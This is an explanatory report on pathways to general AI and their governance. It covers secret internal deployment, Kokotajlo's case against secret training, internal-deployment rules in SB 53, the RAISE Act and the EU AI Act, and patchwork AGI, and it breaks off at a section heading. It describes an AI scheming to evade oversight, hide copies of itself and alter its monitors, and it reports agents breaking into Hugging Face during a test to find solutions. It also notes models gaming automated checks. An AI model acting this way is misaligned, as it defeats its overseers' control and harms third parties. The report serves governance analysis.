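# How general AI might be developed: in secret, in several places at once, by states or by bad actors, and what each pathway means for governance

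## What a pathway to general AI is

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system at least as good as skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work, from writing software to running a research project. People disagree about when it will arrive, and some think it already has. How it will arrive is just as uncertain. One company might build it and tell nobody. Several rivals might reach it within months of each other, or a government might run the project, openly or in secret. In any of these cases, copies might soon reach criminals.

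A pathway is the set of circumstances in which someone first builds general AI: who controls it, how many projects are close to it, who knows of it, and how it spreads. The pathway matters for governance (the laws, treaties and company rules that steer the technology) because a measure that suits one pathway may be useless in another. For example, requiring companies to report their best models does nothing about a military project that no government has admitted to, and a treaty between two states does little if anyone can download the model.

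### Where different authors set the bar

The definition of AGI above is one of many. In *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) define it more strictly, as AI that can perform any intellectual task that humans can. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, use a less demanding standard, the versatility and proficiency of one well-educated adult. They divide cognition into ten equally weighted abilities, following a standard psychological theory of intelligence, and test AI systems on tasks adapted from human tests. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 per cent and its GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57 per cent. Both scored zero for storing new long-term memories. These scores are now dated. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish the human-level AI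 they measure from "economy-level" AI, which would need the specialised know-how of a whole workforce. The definition above, which refers to "skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work", is closer to economy-level AI.

Whether current systems count as general AI depends heavily on the definition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) applies several families of definition to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim holds only under definitions based on task performance. It does not hold under Google DeepMind's ladder of AGI levels, the psychometric approach, or the researcher François Chollet's approach, which measures how efficiently a system learns new skills. Under economic definitions, it cannot be settled without evidence that AI is replacing workers. One person did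 all the scoring, on evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the individual verdicts deserve little weight, but it is hard to dispute that they differ. Forecasts also vary with the definition. In survey results that Aguilera Briones cites, researchers gave even odds that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, but even odds of full automation of labour only by 2116.

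*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects comparison with humans as a standard for AI, on the grounds that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way and that speed of adaptation to new tasks is easier to measure. That may be right scientifically, but for governance the comparison is defensible on practical grounds, because states and companies care about AGI largely for its potential to do work that now requires scarce experts.

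The dispute took on practical importance on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra and its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters "Welcome to the AGI era". He also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, he replied that the term no longer had any contractual effect. It had such an effect under an earlier agreement with Microsoft. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, concluded that AGI had become a marketing term. By Brockman's standard, the pathway is already settled, because an American company developed AGI first and announced it at a press briefing. If AGI must instead match skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work, his remarks do not establish that anyone has built it, and the pathway is still open.

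### What goes into a frontier model

A frontier developer is an organisation that trains models at or near the best current capability. It needs chips, algorithms, data and skilled people.

Chips are the easiest of these to count. Analysts add up different makes in H100-equivalents (H100e), each equal to the computing capacity of one H100, a chip made by the American company Nvidia. In *Advanced AI*, a set of scenarios from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) expected the largest public models of mid-2026 to take well over 10²⁷ arithmetic operations to train. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second in theory and perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice, so 10²⁷ operations would take 300,000 H100e a little over three months. Few organisations can pay for that. Pavel and colleagues therefore treat high resource requirements as keeping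 the number of developers small.

Algorithms are the methods that turn chips and data into capability. A better algorithm gets the same result from fewer chips, so a breakthrough could suddenly let many more organisations try to build general AI. Researchers also take their knowledge of algorithms with them when they change employers. In one scenario from Özcan and colleagues, rivals hire away the leader's researchers and learn how its new system works, and another company matches it within four months.

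Training data used to be mostly text from the internet, which is finite. Developers now also let models practise on tasks whose answers software can check, such as mathematics and code, though models sometimes learn to pass the check without doing the task. Skilled people design all of this, and they tend to gather in the same places. Pavel and colleagues write that research universities, venture capital and skilled immigration have historically reinforced one another in ways competitors found hard to copy.

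Training produces the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model, and running a copy takes far fewer chips than training did. Some developers let anyone download the weights, which makes the model open-weight, and nobody can recall it afterwards. Others keep the weights and sell access. Every model goes through a period when only its developer has it. Developers can use a model inside the company, whether or not they release it, and this use is called internal deployment.

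In late 2026 the frontier developers are all companies, most of them American or Chinese. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known in the United States, where Meta and xAI also train very large models. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI are among the leading Chinese developers, and they publish many of their models as open weights. How far apart these companies are depends on the measure, and the products they sell are an imperfect guide to the models they have. Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026) reports that at the start of December 2026 OpenAI was selling a specialised security model, GPT-6 Cyber, through Amazon's cloud, while its chief executive, Sam Altman, described the next class of models as the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe. Altman has a product to promote, and outsiders had no way to check his claim.

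### Why a small lead could grow

A lead is the time a rival would need to reach the leader's present capability. Many people who worry about who gets to AGI first are thinking of automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of improving AI. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, the web edition of the scenarios above, makes the strong claim that automation could compress years of advances into months.

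Suppose one AI developer is three months behind another and both progress at the same ordinary pace. The leader then builds a model good enough to triple the speed of its research. The follower reaches that point three months later, by which time the leader has made another nine months' worth of ordinary progress. The gap in capability has tripled, but the lead is still three months, because the follower now also works at triple speed and can make nine months' worth of progress in three.

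The lead itself grows only if something makes the follower slower at the same stage, and the obvious candidate is a shortage of chips. A follower with fewer chips to run its AI researchers on might speed up only one and a half times. It would then need six months to cover the same ground, which doubles the lead, and the lead would keep growing for as long as the follower was slower. Leaked ideas or stolen weights limit the lead's growth, as does any bottleneck that automation fails to remove, such as experiments that need scarce chips however clever the researcher is. The claim that a small lead could become decisive therefore combines two separate claims, that automation greatly speeds up research and that followers cannot get the same speed-up.

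### Four questions that fix a pathway

The first question is who controls the project, meaning who can decide what the system does and whether to stop it. Ownership is only a rough guide to control, since a government can direct a company it does not own.

Pathways also differ in the lead, which measures how many other developers are close behind. A country can reduce that number at home by setting up a centralised project that absorbs or replaces its separate frontier developers, but this does not remove rivals abroad. An alliance could do the same among its members.

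A description of a pathway should include who knows about the project and what they know. Staff, government, competitors, foreign states and the public have to be considered separately, because one group may know what another does not. The Manhattan Project, for example, was hidden from the American public while Soviet spies were reporting on it. OpenAI's existence is public knowledge, but hardly anyone outside the company knows what its best unreleased model can do. Competitors also lack information about each other. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports that OpenAI, in an essay on ChatGPT's fourth anniversary, said it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards.

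The last question is how fast the result spreads. Pavel and colleagues describe three routes: the owner may publish the weights, a thief may take them, or AGI may turn out to be cheap enough that others build their own. The first route depends on the owner's choice, the second on security and the third on cost, so blocking one leaves the other two open. Where spread is fast, much depends on resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harmful uses of AI that nobody prevented.

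Three invented cases show how the answers can vary. The third is a covert project, an AI project whose existence a state hides from other states.

| | Company with an undisclosed model | Publicly announced national programme | Covert state project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls it? | The firm's executives and board | A government, perhaps through contractors | A government, probably its military or security services |
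| How many others are close? | None or several, and the firm may not know | None or several | None or several, and outsiders cannot easily tell |
| Who knows? | Some staff, perhaps the government | Everyone knows the project exists, though its results may be classified | A small circle, while other states at most suspect |
| How fast does it spread? | Slowly, unless someone steals the weights or the firm publishes them | Slowly if the state guards the weights, at once if it publishes them | Slowly, unless there is a theft or a leak |

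The second row is nearly the same in all three columns because we can know that a state runs a project, or that a company is hiding a model, without knowing how many competitors are close behind. The other answers are almost as independent of each other. A national programme could keep its weights secret or publish them, and two covert projects could run at the same time. A few combinations are impossible, such as a project publishing its weights while keeping them secret.

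### Date, pathway and later speed

Arguments about AGI often run the pathway together with the date of arrival and with how quickly AI improves afterwards. *Advanced AI Governance*, a review of the research literature, files them separately. Timelines and the trajectory of progress are technical parameters there, while the question of who is most likely to develop advanced AI is a deployment parameter. (The same review uses "developmental paths" for technical approaches, such as scaling up present methods or emulating a human brain. That is a different sense of the word.)

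All three can vary independently, but they affect one another. An early date favours whoever already has the chips and the staff, which at present means a few companies. A later date gives governments time to build their own programmes and followers time to catch up. Speed after arrival changes how much the winner gains from a given pathway. In the example above, a three-month lead was worth three months of ordinary progress before automation and nine months of it afterwards.

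### Two published sets of scenarios

Özcan and colleagues published their five scenarios in July 2025 and placed them on two axes, the speed of AI progress and the concentration of development. They acknowledge that the axes are not precisely defined and the placements are approximate. In "Plateau", training data runs short, progress stalls, and many developers distribute smaller models widely. In "Big AI", a few American companies dominate because training costs billions and the United States controls critical parts of the chip supply, while concerns about liability discourage developers from releasing model weights. The other three scenarios cover geopolitical competition and a rapid take-off driven by self-improving AI.

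Each scenario has two endings. "Plateau" can end in a calm period of cheap, useful tools. In its other ending, an open-weight company's safeguards fail and criminals run automated attacks on retailers, logistics networks and municipal governments. Smaller companies are the most exposed to these attacks.

Slow progress does not remove the problem of spread. The stall they imagined, with capabilities levelling off further by late 2026, has not come on schedule. Altman said in December that progress had accelerated sharply during the year, and by then people were publicly arguing about whether AGI had arrived.

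Pavel and colleagues built eight scenarios from a literature review and 26 interviews, mostly with AI experts. They chose the futures with the largest impact rather than the most probable ones. One axis of the scenarios is again the centralisation of development, and the other is the geopolitical result.

| | United States gains | Its adversaries gain | Both lose power | Nobody completes AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
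| Several actors race | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Cold War 2 | The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle |
| One actor leads | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage | The AGI Coup | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

Only the rows describe pathways, since the columns describe their consequences. The top row also mixes pathways that call for different policies. In "Cold War 2", AGI stays so expensive that only large companies and states can build it, and the United States and China end up with roughly equal systems. In "The Wild Frontier", AGI is cheap or its weights get out, so criminals and political radicals have it too. Export controls on chips might help somewhat in the first scenario and very little in the second. Pavel and colleagues acknowledge that their two axes influence each other, and that cheaper training would make it harder for any single actor to dominate.

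Neither set gives probabilities or makes secrecy an axis. But secrecy is central to "The Corked Bottle", in which states respond to a serious AI accident by signing a treaty that restricts AGI development and opens their data centres to international monitoring. The United States and China both sign but secretly keep developing AGI. The treaty's weak point is verification, the measures that give one party justified confidence that another is following the agreed rules. These measures are patchy, so each state watches the other for indirect signs of cheating, such as sudden scientific breakthroughs or unusual changes in economic growth.

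## Secret development inside a company

A company that builds general AI does not have to tell anyone straight away. It can use the model internally, and the most valuable use may be building the next model. This is undisclosed internal deployment if outsiders do not know that the model exists or what it can do.

Many of the company's own staff may also be unaware of a model it develops in secret. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes internal models open to all staff, to selected teams, or only to a few leaders. Other AI systems may also use the model, and could in principle be its only users.

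Undisclosed deployment is easy to confuse with ordinary trade secrecy. A developer that sells access to a model without publishing its training methods is keeping a trade secret, but outsiders can still test what the model does. Undisclosed deployment also differs from restricted release, in which the developer announces a model but lets only chosen partners use it, so the public knows about a capability it cannot try.

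A developer may also fail to notice what its own systems can do or are doing. Stix and colleagues suggest that companies may discover the abilities of internal models through everyday staff use rather than systematic testing. A duty to report helps little in that case, because a company cannot report what it has not noticed, but better monitoring might help.

Internal models also tend to run with fewer restrictions than the ones on sale. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes "helpful-only" versions that companies use for research, which comply with any request. An internal model may also be allowed to change the company's code or launch training runs, which no customer's chatbot can do.

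### Kokotajlo's argument

In 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts AI progress, argued against secrecy in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He defines AGI as a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive job.

1. Frontier capabilities exist for some months before the public hears of them. His guess is a typical gap of three to nine months.
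2. The leaders of an AGI project will want to make the gap longer, while they use the system to build more powerful ones.
3. During the gap, a few dozen people will have the job of finding out whether the system is safe, and a similarly small group of executives and officials will decide what to do about their findings.
4. Even if the system is safe, that small group will have unusual power over everyone else.

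Kokotajlo concludes that the most likely result is a superhuman system that is misaligned (it has goals its developers did not intend) while the people in charge believe it is fine. He used to think openness was the greater danger because it would make rivals race harder, but he now expects them to race about as hard as they can regardless. He writes that he is not confident in the argument, and is even less confident in any particular set of remedies.

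The premises are separate claims, so someone could accept that companies hold models back for a few months and still doubt that they would hide general AI for a year.

### How long companies keep models to themselves

The older evidence fits his guess. Stix and colleagues note that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. OpenAI also finished Voice Engine, a speech model, in late 2022 and made it public in early 2024. An Anthropic employee told a journalist that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out. But these are only the cases somebody chose to mention, and Stix and colleagues acknowledge finding little public evidence.

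A more recent estimate falls below the bottom of Kokotajlo's range. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, reported in May 2026 that the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal commentary since updated, cites this figure. The two estimates may not measure quite the same thing, because METR compares the best internal and public models, while Kokotajlo counts from when a capability first exists to when it is announced.

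Even a short period of secrecy could create a large gap in capability. If automated research tripled the pace of progress, as in the previous section's example, a company could make six months of ordinary progress in two months of secrecy.

The best-documented case of secret development in 2026 is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The model existed by March, when METR evaluated an early version. Anthropic gave access to selected partners, and METR added the model to its public chart of AI capabilities on 8 May. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a model from the same family, to the general public. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss (2026), Fable 5 had extra protections that sent disallowed queries to the older Claude Opus 4.8 or left them unanswered. Three days after the release, the US Commerce Department directed Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos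 5, citing national security.

About three months passed between METR's evaluation and general release, and the public knew of the model for at least the last month. The model was restricted far more than it was secret. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, treats the Mythos release as part of a growing pattern of companies limiting access on security grounds. Restricted release can leave most people without a capability, but they can still debate it because they know it exists.

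More routine releases also follow a period of internal use. Pistillo collects statements about this from system cards, the safety documents that developers publish with their models. Anthropic's staff used several versions of Claude Opus 4.6 during the late stages of its training, and they used Opus 4.7 substantially before its release. OpenAI's staff used a pre-final version of GPT-5.5. The companies disclosed this internal use only when they were releasing the models.

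OpenAI has also disclosed models that the public could not use. In July 2026 it revealed an internal model for tasks that take a long time to complete. It has also kept a mathematics model unreleased and shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. People outside the company learned that these models existed, so none of them stayed secret. We cannot tell from the disclosure dates how long the secrecy lasted, because it began when each capability first existed. In December, Sam Altman praised OpenAI's next class of models, but the public could not check his claims and learned even less from them.

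These cases are biased, because a company that successfully hid its best model would not appear among them. They are evidence against the claim that companies already routinely hide their best models for long periods, but they are much weaker evidence about what a company would do with a model that could replace its researchers.

### Whether a company would hide general AI

Kokotajlo expects company leaders to fear that disclosure would provoke a public backlash and make competitors race harder. They may also worry that somebody will shut the project down. Stix and colleagues add a commercial motive. If the first company to reach AGI can take most of the market, a company trying to get there first has a reason to deny competitors any use of its best systems.

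The obvious objection to secret development is that frontier training costs billions, and a company that keeps a good model secret gives up the customers and investors that releasing it would bring. Kokotajlo doesn't reply to this directly, but Stix and colleagues argue that income from selling access may look small beside what a company could gain by using the model itself, for example by expanding from hundreds of researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions. Their reply only works once AI can do most of a researcher's job, and until then the company still has to pay for chips.

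A company could also sell a weaker model and keep its best one private, which would bring in revenue without revealing much. This works until a rival sells something better than the weaker model and customers leave. At least one company, Safe Superintelligence, plans to sell nothing until it has built a safe superintelligence. It says this is its only goal and only product, so it may never sell what it builds along the way.

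Staff could also leak. Google employees exposed Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, and the company's work on Maven, a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage. Kokotajlo replies that an AGI project would need fewer people than these did, because AI would do much of the research. He also expects companies to divide staff into silos, so that few employees see the whole project.

He predicts that the company would tell the White House, even if its leaders had bad intentions. A president who learned of the project from a whistleblower might shut it down, but one who already knew, and who thought the technology had to be kept from China, would more likely see the whistleblower as a traitor. This is speculation, but it points to a weakness in relying on leaks, since a leak only helps if someone with authority wants to act on it.

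Some readers who commented on *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* doubted that there would be much of a secret. One argued that progress is almost predictable because everyone knows that AGI needs longer tasks, better memory and fewer hallucinations, so a company nine months ahead is presumably ahead on those. Another thought that investors and people in the industry would basically know what was happening, but that without a credible source everyone else could dismiss it as hype. If that is right, the public mainly lacks proof, and a rumour that a company has automated its research is not enough for a legislature to act on.

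Rivals catching up would also limit how long secrecy could last. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones on average, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Adding METR's two months suggests that anyone could download a model with a given capability roughly six months after it first appeared inside a company. The sum is crude, since it combines averages from different measures. But it suggests that, at the present pace, a company could not hide a *kind* of capability from the public for long, even if it said nothing about its own models.

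Automated research could break this pattern, because the leader might widen its lead over followers with fewer chips. A hidden model would then be ahead of anything outsiders could compare it with. So the objection is strong under today's conditions but fairly weak in a rapid take-off, the case Kokotajlo cares about.

### Who would judge whether it is safe

Kokotajlo imagines some hard decisions that the people inside an AGI project would have to make. They would have to decide whether the system should always obey its official instructions, or refuse and alert the public if the company becomes corrupt. They would also have to decide whether to retrain it so that they can monitor its reasoning, even if that takes time and makes it less capable. If the system behaves well, they would have to judge whether it is safe or only pretending to be.

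More people would help with some of these. Kokotajlo claims that openness would bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to the study of the models and of the company's safety arguments. The range is so wide that it is a guess, but an increase is plausible. Outsiders can also say that a launch should wait without risking their share options or their relationships with colleagues, which a company's own researchers have to consider.

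Premise three is too strong for current models, though. Just Security, a law and policy journal, reported in 2026 that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had signed agreements with three more companies to evaluate models before deployment. METR has also learned something about internal models. These arrangements may not extend to general AI. If the government treats the project as a military secret, it will probably want fewer outsiders involved, as Kokotajlo expects.

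He also gives rough odds for the different kinds of misalignment that could result. They add up to 95 per cent and include types missing from his own list, so they do not help in estimating the risk. The weaker claim, that it is dangerous to have few people looking for a mistake if one is possible and the system might hide it, does not depend on these odds.

The claim about power is harder to answer with openness. One critic in the comments argued that whoever sets the system's goals will hold power, and that publicity might lead the government to take over. The critic added that there is no good way to let humanity as a whole decide. Publicity may still matter, because courts, legislatures and voters can resist a seizure of power only if they know about it. The later section on single projects covers how insiders might seize power.

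### Apollo's two threat scenarios

Stix and colleagues describe in more detail what could go wrong while nobody outside the company is watching. In their loss-of-control scenario, a company automates AI research with a system that turns out to be scheming, meaning it covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend.

The example starts with a harmless task. The company tells the system to improve AI research, and the system makes training three times cheaper. The developers are impressed and give it harder work, more chips and more freedom. It then runs into obstacles such as ethics reviews, legal checks and people who want to change its objective, and it learns that getting around them leads to better results. Each success reinforces the habit, until the system routinely seeks resources and avoids oversight. By that stage it may have hidden copies of itself or altered the software that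 monitors it.

The company might not catch this because it is replacing its systems so quickly. Stix and colleagues offer a calculation to show how fast that could be. They assume that algorithms normally become three times more efficient each year, meaning that the same performance takes a third of the computing power. They then suppose that AI triples this to nine times a year. Since two successive threefold gains make a ninefold one, a year's progress would take six months:

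$$9^{t} = 3 \quad\Rightarrow\quad t = \tfrac{1}{2}\ \text{year}.$$

This calculation describes a doubling of speed. If research went three times as fast, algorithms would achieve three threefold gains in a year, a factor of 27, and a year's progress would take four months. So the calculation understates the effect of its own premise. It also assumes that the speed-up is continuous and that there are no bottlenecks.

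Some evidence supports the other half of the scenario. By 2025, researchers had observed frontier models scheming in controlled tests, though incompetently. That is far from a system secretly taking over a company's infrastructure, and Stix and colleagues present the story as hypothetical. Secrecy also removes outside warning, because an internal model has no customers to notice when it behaves strangely or suddenly improves.

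In the other scenario, people accumulate power undetected, using a system that does what they want. A company achieves an "intelligence explosion", a rapid series of improvements in which each AI system helps build a better one. Because the improvements come almost entirely from software, outsiders who watch for new data centres or large chip purchases see nothing unusual. The company can then outcompete other firms in almost any sector, or a few of its leaders can use the system against an elected government.

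The scenario depends heavily on the claim that better software alone is enough to keep improving AI. If better AI keeps requiring much more hardware, a company cannot hide its progress so easily. Even then, outsiders would have trouble telling what the hardware was for, because a data centre serving customers looks much like one running AI systems that do research.

### Whether existing law reaches internal models

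Most product law starts to apply when a product goes on the market. Kwon and Casper examined how far newer AI laws, as of January 2026, go beyond this.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, signed that December and due to take effect on 1 January 2027, are nearly identical on this point. Both define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, and the duty to publish a report on a new model depends on that. A company that never releases a model never has to publish one. But both laws also have separate rules on internal use for large frontier developers, who must:

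- explain in a published safety framework how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight;
- review those assessments when deciding to release a model "or use it extensively internally";
- send the regulator a confidential summary of the risks from internal use every quarter;
- say in reports of serious incidents whether internal use was involved.

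So both laws cover a model that only its developer uses. The regulator learns about the risks and the public sees the company's general method, but neither law requires the company to tell the public that a particular internal model exists or what it can do.

Both laws leave the company a lot of discretion. Neither defines "extensively". The quarterly summaries omit the underlying test results, and the regulator cannot independently check them. The company also decides which changes to a model are large enough to report. Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that a company assesses in January and then trains a little further every day in February. By March it may be much more capable, though no single change was large enough to report.

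It is disputed whether the European Union's AI Act covers a general-purpose model that stays inside the company that developed it. The Act distinguishes these models from the AI systems that companies build around them. It applies to a system once someone puts it into service, which includes the developer's own use, but to a model only once someone places it on the market. On a simple reading, a model used only internally is therefore outside the Act. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model supports this reading, because it excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

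Pistillo finds the opposite reading more persuasive. A model is not very useful for research until the company connects it to tools, code and chips, which makes it part of a system. Recital 97, one of the Act's explanatory notes, says that a model should count as placed on the market when its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. The European Commission's guidelines also list use in internal processes as an example of placing a model on the market.

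But the same recital has an exception for models used in purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A company that uses a model to build its next commercial product would struggle to rely on this exception, but one that planned to sell nothing until it reached superintelligence might have a better claim, at least for a while. That second case is close to the pathway Kokotajlo fears.

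Another exemption covers systems built and used only for scientific research and development. Kwon and Casper argue that speeding up the development of commercial models does not qualify, because it is research towards a product. No court has settled any of this. An American company might come under the Act if its European staff used the system or its output, but possibly not if all the work stayed in the United States.

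Even where the Act applies, the regulator may not learn much. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models asks companies to assess serious risks throughout a model's life, but the detailed report on each model is due when the company places that model on the market. Kwon and Casper conclude that for purely internal models the regulator would mostly see a high-level description of the company's procedures. This seems to fit poorly with their reading of Recital 97, under which many internal models would count as on the market and would presumably need the report too.

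| | Does it reach a model used only internally? | What the regulator receives |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Yes, for large frontier developers | Quarterly risk summaries, and reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | Yes, if someone develops, deploys or operates the model at least partly in New York | The same summaries, incident reports within 72 hours, and a register of developers |
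| EU AI Act and code of practice | Disputed, but probably yes if the model is part of a system in use in the EU | The company's safety framework and serious incidents; detailed model reports if the model counts as on the market |

A regulator can demand documents only from companies it knows about, and a developer with no products may not attract attention. New York's register fixes this problem, but California leaves it open. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from 2025, had a worse version of it. The bill would have let officials request code and model weights from any covered developer, but its ban on non-compliant deployment would have applied only when a model left the developer's custody.

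Newer federal bills deal with internal use directly. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues) describes two from 2026. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would require confidential summaries of risks from internal use and incident reports within 72 hours, much as the state laws do. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, goes further in one respect, because it would require a company to report an internal model that had shown, unprompted, that it could materially speed up or automate AI research. This requirement comes closer to the event that matters because it applies even if no accident has happened.

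### Public reporting

Kokotajlo wants companies to promise not to train AGI in secret, and wants rules that would make it hard to break the promise unnoticed. Once a company's models passed a set score on certain tests, it would publish its best internal results and give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model it still used internally. It would also publish a safety case, a structured argument that its systems are not endangering the public, and let its employees criticise the document without asking permission.

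One commenter objected that this would help competitors a great deal. Good results show rivals which research directions work and help them raise money, and access to the model lets them train their own on its answers. Another commenter replied that what matters is the effect on safety. If a bigger lead would not make companies spend more on safety, a closer race does less harm than it seems, and the information could bring in people outside the companies. Neither side had measured how much rivals would gain.

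Fist and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, take a middle position. They want companies to publish far more about how AI improves and how much of their own research they have automated, and think leading competitors in the United States and China already understand most of the general technical trends. But they would require publication only of information about risk management, and would keep some cutting-edge breakthroughs out of public view.

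Disclosing test scores but keeping training methods secret seems sensible. The public mostly needs to know what is possible, and a test score shows this without teaching rivals how to do it. Disclosing even a score has some downside, and the later section on competing projects discusses how far such information worsens a race.

Misuse is easier to limit than imitation, because Kokotajlo would not publish weights, so terrorists could not run the models freely, and companies could monitor what the 10,000 researchers did. Commenters disagreed about unrestricted "helpful-only" models, because a legitimate safety researcher may ask the same dangerous questions as a criminal. One commenter suggested limiting how much each researcher could use the model and having people audit about one in a thousand conversations.

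Stix and colleagues propose that companies share less information, and with fewer people. A company would write a system card before it starts using a model *internally*, and give it to cleared staff and relevant government agencies. In return, the government might offer access to energy or help with security. This would give officials time to prepare, but it would do little about Kokotajlo's worry that officials and executives might keep the secret together.

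### Whistleblowers and embedded evaluators

Whistleblower protection places little burden on companies and reveals nothing while a company behaves well. SB 53 requires large developers to offer an anonymous channel for concerns and to give monthly updates on their investigations. Its protections cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so they may not cover an engineer who helps train the model but has no such responsibility. The RAISE Act, as Kwon and Casper describe it, has no equivalent.

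The protection also depends on whether staff know enough to be worried. If a company keeps its teams apart, an employee may see that the next model is arriving unusually fast without knowing that an AI system is designing it. An employee who does speak out also has to persuade people who have heard many exaggerated claims about AI.

An embedded evaluator is an outside expert who works inside the company, with continuing access to its internal models and to the staff who use them, and so does not have to wait for a worried employee to come forward. Nuclear power offers a precedent. Kwon and Casper point out that American plants have government inspectors on site with real-time access to monitoring data.

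Embedded evaluators are better suited to internal models than pre-release tests, which may never happen if the company does not plan to release the model. A quarterly summary can also miss changes in a system that is updated daily. An evaluator on site could see that a model had started to run experiments on its own, compare that with what the company told its regulator, and perhaps notice behaviour that the company had overlooked.

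An evaluator working inside the company would need to know about every capable model in use, including those reserved for a few leaders, and would need enough computing power to test them. It also matters who pays the evaluator and who can dismiss them, as it does for financial auditors. Most of all, evaluators need the right to take a serious concern outside the company, because the public is no better informed if they can report only to its executives.

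## Several projects at once

An evaluator inside one company sees only that company's models. If other projects are also close to general AI, how careful each one can be depends partly on the others.

"Parallel development" covers three situations. Rivals may race with the same method, each knowing roughly where the others are, as the frontier developers do now. Groups that have never heard of each other may make the same discovery independently. General capability may also come from many AI systems working together, none of which is an AGI by itself. Racing companies can negotiate with each other, but not with a project they don't know about. A licence for AGI developers is useless if no single developer has built an AGI.

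### Independent discovery

Public-key cryptography lets two people exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key. James Ellis, of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, showed in 1970 that this was possible in principle, and his colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973. GCHQ kept both results secret until 1997. In 1976 the American researchers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the same idea, and a year later three researchers at MIT arrived at essentially the same method as Cocks.

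Secrecy gave GCHQ a lead of about six years on the idea and four on the method, but could not stop outsiders from thinking of both themselves. It also meant that only GCHQ could tell when the two sides were level. From 1976 it could read in public journals that outsiders had caught up, while the outsiders did not know anyone had been ahead of them.

The comparison with AI works better for ideas than for finished systems. Cocks needed little more than pencil and paper, whereas a group that found a better training method would still need many chips to build general AI with it. Two laboratories could easily find the same method, because their staff read the same papers and run into the same bottlenecks. But unless the method also made training very cheap, most groups able to use it would already be watching each other.

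A group that uses a different method is more likely to surprise the others. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues that American and European companies have bet mainly on language models, while the Chinese state also funds other routes to general AI, some of them inspired by the brain. One such group is the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, whose director, Zhu Songchun, doubts that training on ever more text will produce general intelligence. Research programmes and statements of intent are weak evidence that any of these routes is close to working. If one did work, though, rankings of language models might give no warning, and companies discussing common limits might not have included the group that developed it.

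### General capability without a single AGI

Tomašev and colleagues argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork" of AI agents that each fall short of AGI but have complementary skills. The agents might form a group that acts as a unit, as people do in a corporation. They might also trade with each other, and prices would then coordinate them without anyone giving orders.

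Suppose a company wants to know whether to build a factory. One AI agent collects the figures, another runs the statistics, a third checks local planning law, and a fourth buys these services from whichever agents offer the best price. None of them could do the whole job alone. If enough agents sell enough different skills, the market might do nearly all cognitive work, even though no developer trained a single system that could do all of it.

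Rules that apply to individual models would work poorly for a general AI made up of many interacting agents. Every agent could pass its safety tests, and their interactions could still be dangerous. It would also be unclear who should stop the system, since nobody would control all of it. Tomašev and colleagues propose keeping agents in separate virtual economies, with rules for transactions, records that auditors can inspect, and reputations that agents can lose. That only helps if the agents stay in those economies, and their owners will often want them to deal with the outside world.

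A group of AI agents can go wrong together. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test at OpenAI, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently because they had concluded it might hold the test's solutions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later described the agents as sacrificing themselves for the group's success.

Amodei (2026) warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of this kind might be able to take over the entire internet. These agents all ran inside one company, which could switch them off, but no single owner could switch off a whole patchwork spread across many owners.

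It is doubtful whether general AI will arrive as a patchwork of agents from many developers. Most agents today run on a few general-purpose models, and a better general model often beats a specialised one at its speciality. If that continues, a handful of frontier developers will supply nearly all the agents in any patchwork, and governments could still govern most of it by regulating those developers.

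### How close the frontier developers are

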